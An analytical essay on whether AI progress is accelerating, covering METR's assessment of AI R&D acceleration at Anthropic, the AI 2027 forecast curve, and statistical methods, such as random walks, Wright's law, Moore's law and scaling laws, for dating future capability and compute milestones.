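A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the growth rate might not show up.

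When companies release models more often, the record rises in more frequent steps, which can be mistaken for faster progress. To account for this, Epoch AI also reran its analysis with values filled in for every day between releases, and the broad conclusions held.

METR had earlier compared curves on models from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The comparison predates most reasoning models, so it cannot show whether growth has sped up since.

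Adding together quantities that grow at different rates can also produce a false alarm. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covered. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger share of it.

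If one company's revenue starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, their total goes from 11 to 45, then to about 223 and 1,429. The total's annual growth factor rises from 4.1 to 4.9 to 6.4, although each company grows at a constant rate. The factor would keep rising towards ten but never exceed it. Fitting each company separately would show the two constant rates and this limit, while fitting only the total would suggest a growth rate that rises without limit.

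### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models that outsiders cannot see, to test whether the company's progress had accelerated. It measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

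Including unreleased models changes the estimate, which was about 1.7 in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, before METR added the newest internal models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate otherwise hadn't changed.

The philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar objection, that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that allowing for such a gain lowers Ord's estimate of the speed-up to about 1.4. A one-off gain brings later milestones forward without changing the gaps between them. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and a large model adds 5 more, that year's gain is 1.5 times the usual one, but the next year's gain may be 10 again.

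METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with other benchmarks and without certain models, and almost every version still gave a rate about twice as fast. Anthropic's acceleration looked smaller, however, when compared with other companies' models. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after checking it against public data.

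Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. METR's researchers say the redacted evidence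 strengthened their conclusion, which gives readers who trust METR more reason to accept it, but outsiders still can't test it.

### What might explain a speed-up

The best explanation for the 2024 change is reinforcement learning and the reasoning models it produced. The timing fits, and the gains are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. Judgement has improved less. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

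If this is the main cause, the faster growth should be temporary, because reinforcement learning's share of compute cannot keep rising. For this reason, the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic's speed-up is hard to explain in the same way. METR compared it with a period that began in March 2024, and Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI's slope to April 2024. METR's baseline therefore already includes most of the gains from the first reasoning models, and the 1.9 is a further acceleration.

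METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up to the use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The speed-up began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at a time. Rodriguez reports that early in 2026 Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, and that by August it was doing about a quarter, under human supervision. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at up to 12-fold, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

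According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, so it is unclear how much AI has contributed. This matters for forecasts because AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the wait for each better model, and the growth rate would keep rising. Spending can raise the growth rate only while budgets grow at an increasing rate.

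Changes in the tests could make progress appear to accelerate without any of these causes. Lewis (2026), who is sceptical of capability scales, suspects in *General capability* that this happened in 2024. The effect can be large: when METR changed its test suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's result, which held through several changes of benchmark.

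Chance is hard to rule out, even though several charts show acceleration. METR's second suite covered only 11 models that set a record, and three unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic. Three of Epoch AI's four measures show acceleration, which is better evidence than one would be, but the measures include many of the same models and concentrate on the same subjects. The evidence that the growth rate changed in 2024 on easily checked tasks is fairly strong. The evidence for another change in late 2025 is good for Anthropic but weaker for the industry.

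### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, supported *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One argument for this kind of curve is that later doublings should be easier. Going from one-day to two-day tasks may require an AI to learn to plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes, while going from one-year to two-year tasks may require few new skills. Another is that if AI eventually succeeds at least half the time on tasks of every length, its 50% horizon becomes infinite, which can never happen with a constant doubling time.

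These arguments make it plausible that doubling times will shorten at some point, but they don't show that the shortening has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. METR's 2025 comparison was evidence against a hyperbola. Epoch AI's later results were more compatible with an upward bend, but the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, which implies a new constant growth rate rather than one that keeps rising.

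The models released since then allow a rough check. Each curve in the table starts at an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, which is about Lifland and Jurkovic's starting point.

| Date | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Constant 3.6-month doubling | First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter | Estimate from actual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1.9 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.4 hours | About 4 hours (Mythos Preview) |
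| October 2026 | 4.7 hours | 9.7 hours | 9.2 hours | About 9 hours (inferred from ECI scores) |
| December 2027 | 40 hours | 144 hours | 1,500 hours | – |

The first estimate is Naam's reading of METR's chart. The second is much less certain than a direct measurement because Naam converted it between scales by comparing ECI scores with OpenAI's internal data. Progress has been faster than a constant 4.5-month doubling time predicts. The curve with a shrinking doubling time matches the October estimate well, but so does a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's newer figure. The predictions of these two curves will differ about tenfold by December 2027, when even noisy measurements should be enough to distinguish them.

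The curve drawn for the scenario rose faster. According to Naam, it had AI completing, by late 2026, software tasks that take people months. A working month is 167 hours, more than 18 times the estimate of nine hours, so on this measure the scenario predicted much faster progress than has occurred. Naam's larger complaint is that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in real work. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents complete just under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

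On research speed, however, the scenario looks slow. Rodriguez notes that *AI 2027* did not expect a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic until early 2027. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines after METR's report. The comparisons conflict because they measure different things, so a curve can be wrong about task length even if the scenario is roughly right about the pace of research.

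### Milestones named after working time

People often describe horizons as an hour, a working day, a week, a month or a year, but these milestones are unevenly spaced even when growth is steady. The table assumes a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, with 8 working hours in a day, 40 in a week, 167 in a month and 2,000 in a year. The last column instead shows the gaps if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

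| From | To | Ratio | Doublings | Gap at a constant rate (months) | Gap if doublings shrink (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | Day | 8 | 3.00 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Day | Week | 5 | 2.32 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Week | Month | 4.2 | 2.06 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Month | Year | 12 | 3.58 | 12.9 | 5.2 |

Even at a constant growth rate, the milestones of an hour, a working day, a week, a month and a year are unevenly spaced, because the successive multiples are eight, five, about four and twelve. The first three gaps get shorter, which could easily be mistaken for acceleration. The fourth is the longest, which might then be mistaken for a stall in progress.

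Even when the doubling time is shrinking, the month-to-year gap is longer than the week-to-month gap before it, so the raw dates can also hide an acceleration. Dividing each gap by its number of doublings removes this problem. At a constant growth rate, every row gives 3.6 months per doubling. In the last column, the time per doubling falls from 3.3 months to 2.5, 1.9 and then 1.5, which shows the acceleration.

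## Dating the next milestone and stating the uncertainty

Even when a trend is steady, its milestones are evenly spaced only on average, because growth varies from year to year. Suppose a quantity grows 2-fold, 10-fold, 3.2-fold and 6.3-fold in four successive years, which is 0.3, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 OOMs. These gains average 0.65 OOMs a year, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical year's distance from the average) of about 0.3. The spacing formula gives 1 / 0.65, or 1.54 years, for the next tenfold increase, but the actual wait could easily be half a year shorter or longer.

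A forecaster can calculate that spread by treating the logarithm of the quantity as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm rises by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so a good year puts every later year ahead too. The wait for a rise of *L* OOMs then has

average = L / μ

standard deviation = σ√(L / μ³)

The average wait is L / μ years, as in the spacing formula. The standard deviation depends on the shocks that build up over that time. Independent shocks partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of time and is σ√(L / μ) OOMs, which in the example is 0.3 × √1.54, or 0.37 OOMs. The quantity climbs 0.65 OOMs a year on average, so a lead or lag of 0.37 OOMs moves the milestone by 0.37 / 0.65, or 0.57 years.

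The next tenfold increase takes about 18 months, give or take 7. The spread is lopsided because slow growth can delay a milestone by more than fast growth can bring it forward. About one wait in ten is shorter than 11 months, and one in ten is longer than 27. The difference between two successive waits has a standard deviation of about 10 months, so a 12-month wait followed by a 22-month one would not be evidence of a slowdown.

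### Noise and an uncertain rate

The forecaster doesn't know μ either. An average of four yearly changes, each with noise of 0.3, has a standard error of 0.3 / √4 = 0.15, so the true rate could easily be 0.5 or 0.8 OOMs a year. One OOM would then take between 1.25 and 2 years, and five would take between 6.25 and 10.

| Rise in OOMs | Expected wait (years) | Spread from shocks | Spread from the uncertain rate | Both together |
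|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | ± 0.6 | ± 0.4 | ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.1 | ± 0.8 | ± 0.7 | ± 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | ± 1.0 | ± 1.1 | ± 1.5 |
| 5 | 7.7 | ± 1.3 | ± 1.8 | ± 2.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | ± 1.8 | ± 3.6 | ± 4.0 |

Shocks cause most of the uncertainty in short forecasts, but error in the estimated rate causes most of it in long ones. A wrong rate pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so its effect grows in proportion to time, while the effect of the shocks grows only with the square root of time. The two effects are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, which here is four.

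In this model the best estimate of the drift μ depends only on the first and last readings, because the yearly changes in between add up to the total change. Measuring monthly instead of yearly would improve the estimate of σ, but only a longer record would improve the estimate of μ much.

A fitted line assumes the opposite, that each departure from the trend is temporary. AI data contain both temporary and lasting departures. Better training methods stay available, so their effect lasts, but AlphaGo Zero's lead over the compute trend was temporary. If the readings are noisy, as time horizons are, fitting a line is safer than using only the two endpoints.

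### Testing the model on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on the costs of real technologies. They gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Then they used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date and checking the answer. For each starting year, they estimated the drift and noise from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost for up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

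Some technologies are much noisier than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by that technology's own yearly noise. If the model is right, the average squared error should be

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

*m* is the number of yearly changes behind the forecast, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ² / m term comes from error in the estimated rate. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the noise from so few points, and equals 2 when *m* is 5. With that *m*, the typical error should be about 1.5 times the yearly noise one year ahead, 4.5 times at five years and 14 times at twenty.

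The errors grew that way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, probably because good and bad years come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond assumed that 63% of each year's shock recurs in the following year, the model matched the errors at almost every forecast distance up to 20 years. For distant milestones, that much persistence makes the standard deviation of the date up to 1.4 times as large. But they chose the 63% to fit the errors, and the estimate from individual cost records was only about 25%, so the higher figure may also compensate for other faults in the model.

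Forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 years of data. This is expected if rates of progress are fairly constant, since old data would otherwise mislead. Beyond about 11 years there were signs that costs fell more slowly than forecast. The choice of technologies probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which ones were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done.

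Technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends. The table applies the milestone formula to four of Farmer and Lafond's estimates, leaving out the uncertainty in the rate.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical yearly shock | Time for a tenfold fall (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.3-fold | 2.7 ± 1.6 |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.3-fold | 4.6 ± 1.0 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 1.16-fold | 23 ± 7 |
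| Low-density polyethylene | 10% | 1.06-fold | 23 ± 3 |

Solar modules and polyethylene, a common plastic, got cheaper at the same rate, yet the date of a tenfold price drop is more than twice as uncertain for solar. The rate of decline alone therefore doesn't determine how wide the range of dates should be. AI prices have been falling faster than any in this sample, so if faster declines tend to be noisier, the noise in AI prices should be large.

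Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. With 33 years of data, their model implies a median price of about $0.15 in 2030 and a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Progress by the calendar or by the amount produced

The random walk assumes that progress depends on time. The main alternative, Wright's law, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of units ever made doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and the generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, was a close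 second. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

The choice of law mattered about a tenth as much as the choice of technology, because production has tended to grow exponentially. If cost falls 20% with every doubling of total production, and total production doubles every two years, then cost falls 20% every two years and both laws predict the same dates. A tenfold fall in cost would take 10.3 doublings, or about 21 years.

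Wright's law and extrapolation by date give different forecasts when production growth changes. If production started doubling every four years instead, Wright's law would put the tenfold fall in cost 41 years away, while extrapolating by date would still put it 21 years away. AI developers' spending is growing unusually fast, so AI trends over time may similarly depend on spending.

Agreement between the two methods is weak support for a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up test, found that forecasts from the two laws were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

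Nagy and colleagues also found that the square root of the logarithmic forecast error grew by about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing pace. They projected from data ending in 2009 that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom in 2020 and about 28 times in 2030.

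### Sudden jumps

Random shocks of the usual size don't account for a breakthrough that skips decades of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for such jumps and measured them in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure at 600 has been rising by 2 units a year and an invention takes it to 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

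Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. Some of these jumps may only reflect gaps in old records. Under a stricter test, which required a clear break from a well-established trend, ten events produced jumps of more than a century. The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The first nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but there is no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper.

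AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its counts are closer to an upper bound than an estimate. Even in this sample, only about 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of over a century. Some jumps also disappear if we fit a different curve. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows several jumps of more than ten years if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we expect hyperbolic growth.

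Neither of the AI trends in the survey contained a ten-year jump. AlexNet's 2012 result in image recognition did not qualify, nor did any chess program's rating between 1984 and 2018. But ten years of progress is a demanding threshold in a fast-moving field. At 0.65 OOMs a year, it is a factor of about three million. A hundredfold leap in training compute would fall far short of that, although it would bring every later milestone forward by about three years.

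### Moore's law as a sixty-year test

Moore's law is the longest test of evenly spaced milestones in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in the trade magazine Electronics that the number of components on the most economical chip was growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He expected that to continue for at least ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his evidence was a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. Extending the line gave a forecast of growth from about 60 components per chip in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975, and the industry roughly kept to it.

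Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant wasting less space on the chip. Moore saw little waste left to remove and expected at most another fourfold gain from this source. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced a doubling about every 21 months, and Moore forecast that by 1980 the number of components per chip would be doubling every two years.

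Moore's revision greatly changed the expected dates of distant milestones. In 1975, a forecaster using the old rate would have expected the next thousandfold increase by 1985, while one using the new rate would have expected it by 1995. Intel's Pentium processor held nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, but yearly doubling from 65,000 would have implied about 68 billion. No statistical range based on the yearly data up to 1975 would have covered that gap. Moore anticipated the change by asking which sources of growth were about to run out. The same question applies to training compute, because longer training runs will soon stop adding to its growth.

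*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) covers Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, so the time needed for a tenfold increase grew from about four years to about seven. Transistor density, the number per square millimetre, rose in six waves. In each, it increased at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

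A tenfold rise about every nine years agrees with the long-run average, since Burg and Ausubel put the later doubling time of density at 33 months. But measuring only during a surge would have put the next milestone about three years too early, and measuring only during a pause would have made the trend seem to be over. Burg and Ausubel looked specifically for pauses, so the number of waves is uncertain. Still, Farmer and Lafond's error data also suggest runs of fast and slow years. Many AI trends have less than nine years of data.

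Companies helped keep Moore's law true by planning their research so that each improvement arrived on schedule, and the Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick (2006) found it odd that people praised the law as a "stable ruler" when Moore had halved the rate within ten years. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore calling the forecast a "lucky extrapolation". It also reports that in September 2022 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead, while Intel's head, Pat Gelsinger, called it "alive and well".

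*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year over some forty years. The doublings came at fairly even intervals only because each had about 14% more researchers working on it than the one before.

If the number of researchers had stopped growing, and if research gets harder as chips get denser rather than simply as time passes, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last. If the first doubling took two years, the sixth would have taken almost four. An evenly spaced record therefore reflects the past pace of progress and the past growth of research effort together, and extending it assumes that both continue.

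### When the trend may end before the milestone

Growth in training compute depends on rising budgets, which can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in step with Moore's law, and growth might return to roughly that rate once spending levels off. Suppose the record for training compute reaches 10^27 operations at the start of 2027, grows fivefold each year until some cut-off date, and doubles every 20 months afterwards.

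| Fast growth ends | 10^28 | 10^30 | 10^32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | mid-2028 | late 2037 | late 2048 |
| Start of 2031 | mid-2028 | early 2032 | early 2043 |
| Start of 2033 | mid-2028 | spring 2031 | mid-2037 |
| Never | mid-2028 | spring 2031 | early 2034 |

Changing the cut-off date doesn't affect the projected date for 10^28, but it shifts the date for 10^32 by almost 15 years. The cut-off also makes the uncertainty one-sided, because an early end to the trend can delay a milestone by many years, but no cut-off can make it arrive earlier than it would under unbroken growth.

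Forecasters don't know the cut-off date, so they usually simulate it. A computer draws a growth rate and a cut-off date at random from plausible ranges, calculates when each milestone arrives, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecaster should then report the median and percentiles rather than the average. If the four rows in the table are equally likely, the average date for 10^30 is early 2033 because of one late case, although two cases reach it by spring 2031 and a third by early 2032. The weights on the cut-off dates depend on a judgement about budgets, chips and electricity, and past growth rates provide little evidence about them.

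### Reporting the date as a range

The steps below use the example from the start of the section, with four yearly changes, a drift of 0.65 OOMs a year and noise of 0.3.

1. Write down today's level, the milestone and the distance between them in OOMs. Here the distance is 1.
2. Take the change in the logarithm over each past year. The average is μ, the standard deviation is σ and the number of changes is *m*. With fewer than four changes, borrow σ from a longer record of something similar.
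3. For each future date, τ years ahead, the central forecast is a rise of μτ. Its standard deviation is σ√(τ + τ² / m).
4. For an 80% range, multiply that standard deviation by 1.64 if there are four yearly changes, or by about 1.3 if there are thirty or more. Add the result to the central forecast for the top of the band, and subtract it for the bottom.
5. The early date is when the top of the band reaches the milestone, and the late date is when the bottom does. Here they are 0.8 and 3.5 years away, around a central date of 1.5 years. For a rise of 5 OOMs they are 5.1 and 13.5 years, around 7.7. (A noisy quantity can touch a level and fall back, so the first crossing tends to come slightly earlier.)
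6. Allow for runs of good and bad years. If 63% of each shock carries over to the next year, the late date for the tenfold rise moves from 3.5 years to about 4.5.
7. List what is driving the growth and ask whether any of it will run out before the milestone. If so, repeat the calculation with a lower rate from that point and give each case a probability.
8. Publish three dates and the condition behind them, for example: "If growth continues as in the past four years, there is a 10% chance of reaching the milestone within 10 months, an even chance within 18 months and a 90% chance within four and a half years." State separately the probability that the trend breaks.

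## Converting compute milestones into capability dates

A forecaster who expects training compute to reach 10^28 operations in mid-2028 still has to estimate what AI will be able to do by then. Evenly spaced compute milestones lead to evenly spaced capability milestones only if every tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain in capability and everything else that improves AI continues at the same pace.

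### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula fitted to experiments that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or its training compute. The best-known ones predict pretraining loss:

L = L_min + k × C^(−a)

*L* is the loss, *C* is compute and *L_min* is the lowest loss any model can reach. The constants *k* and *a* come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in *C* multiplies *L* − *L_min* by 10^(−a), so it always removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss.

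If the loss is 0.90 today, the floor is 0.60 and *a* is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of the remaining avoidable error.

| Compute | Avoidable error | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.300 | 0.900 | – |
| 10 times | 0.238 | 0.838 | 0.062 |
| 100 times | 0.189 | 0.789 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 times | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.039 |

Halving the avoidable error requires 1,000 times as much compute, which takes about 4.3 years if compute grows 5 times a year. The dates are very sensitive to the unknown floor. If the floor were 0.30 and *a* stayed the same, reaching a loss of 0.75 would take about 18 times today's compute instead of 1,000 times.

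*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts that researchers had found such power laws in image classification by 2017. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found one for language models that held over several orders of magnitude, and advised developers to grow models faster than datasets. That advice was wrong, as Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla; the two should grow about equally. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as the one big mistake in developers' model settings. Correcting it gave a better model for the same compute, which is algorithmic progress.

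A forecast of a model's loss does not show which abilities the model will have. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, but Pachocki writes in OpenAI's post on log-perplexity that nobody could have known beforehand which loss would bring which ability. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

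### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

The original scaling laws cover only pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. For example, IT之家 reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI and GPT-4o scored 127, though the two had about the same pretraining loss.

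Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own, with a different shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two. In the first, performance follows an S-curve against the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R₀* is the score before reinforcement learning, *R_max* is the ceiling, *C_mid* is the compute at which the score has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80%, *B* = 1 and *C_mid* = 100 units, the score is 20.6%, 25.5%, 50%, 74.5% and 79.4% at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute. The four tenfold increases in compute add about 5, 25, 25 and 5 points.

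The second law is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which approximates the S-curve far below its ceiling. Both laws fitted the data almost perfectly (R² above 0.99 on average). Their forecasts were accurate in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but less accurate in coding and planning. A tenfold milestone is far beyond that range. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) had more success forecasting one large run from its early stages, but found that training methods have different ceilings, and that the best method at small scale can fall behind at large scale.

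Pretraining and reinforcement learning work together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss performed better, and that this relationship became more consistent as reinforcement learning increased. A single total for training compute doesn't show how that compute was divided between the two. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

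Running a model for users also takes compute, especially if it is a reasoning model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training, and that pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve is an artifact of measurement. Epoch AI cautions that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

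If rising compute per answer explained most of the gains, progress would slow once answers became too expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against that explanation, and one of its readers suggested testing it by comparing the doubling time of running costs with that of the time horizon. Suppose costs doubled every 4 months and horizons every 7. After 28 months, AI would be doing tasks 16 times as long at 128 times the cost, so each hour of work would cost eight times as much. If costs doubled more slowly than horizons, each hour of work would get cheaper.

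### Power-law returns and growing inputs

Steady exponential growth in inputs can produce steady exponential progress even though every one of these relationships has diminishing returns. Suppose output is proportional to input raised to a power *p*. If the input grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the output grows by a constant factor *g^p*. With *p* = 0.45 and compute growing fivefold a year, output roughly doubles every year (5^0.45 = 2.06).

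Power laws such as Wright's law are common in technology. One explanation is that each new idea improves a technology by some percentage, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady progress needs exponentially more effort. The inputs to AI have grown exponentially because chips improve and because good results attract investors and researchers, who fund and carry out the next round of work.

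The argument requires both exponentially growing budgets and a power law. If budgets stop growing exponentially, so does the output, even if the power law still holds. If returns are logarithmic instead, as in the straight-line law for reinforcement learning, exponential growth in compute adds a constant number of points each year.

### The model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the most explicit attempt to turn a compute path into capability dates, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from two simplified summaries of the data, that METR's time horizon had grown at a constant rate and that total research compute (training runs plus experiments) had too. They checked both on OpenAI, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate its spending from 2018 to 2025. Their derivation follows, with all growth rates in OOMs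 per year.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*. *C* is training compute, and *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles *A*.
2. The growth of the horizon is therefore γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*). Here γ, the elasticity, is the number of OOMs of horizon that one OOM of effective compute buys.
3. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. The rate of improvement is proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. *E* is experimental compute, λ measures how much it helps, and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one.
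4. In the long run, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. If algorithms ran ahead of that pace, ideas would get harder to find faster than experimental compute grew, and progress would slow until the two were back in step.
5. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the horizon grows γ × (1 + λ/β) times as fast as research compute.
6. Both growth rates have been constant, so γ must have been constant too, which means that the horizon is a power law in effective compute.

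If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Algorithmic progress does not offset this, because it slows down too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with compute growing this fast, algorithmic progress adjusts within months.

Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030 and assumed that the budget would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that compute per dollar would improve as it had since 2018. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. On that path, AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.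 They call the scenario primarily illustrative.

A slowdown is plausible for physical as well as financial reasons. Epoch AI estimates that a lab spending up to $1 billion can buy chips within about six months. Spending $10 billion to $30 billion requires very large data centers and power plants, which take two to three years to build. At about $300 billion, chip makers must build new factories, which take four to five years.

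### Testing the assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms are nearly the same and only the size changes. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation. Adjusting for models that had too little data for their size raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same.

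The line flattened a little at the top, however. If that bend is real, each further tenfold increase in compute adds less capability, and a slowdown causes a longer delay. In a version of the forecast that included the bend, the slowdown delayed one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

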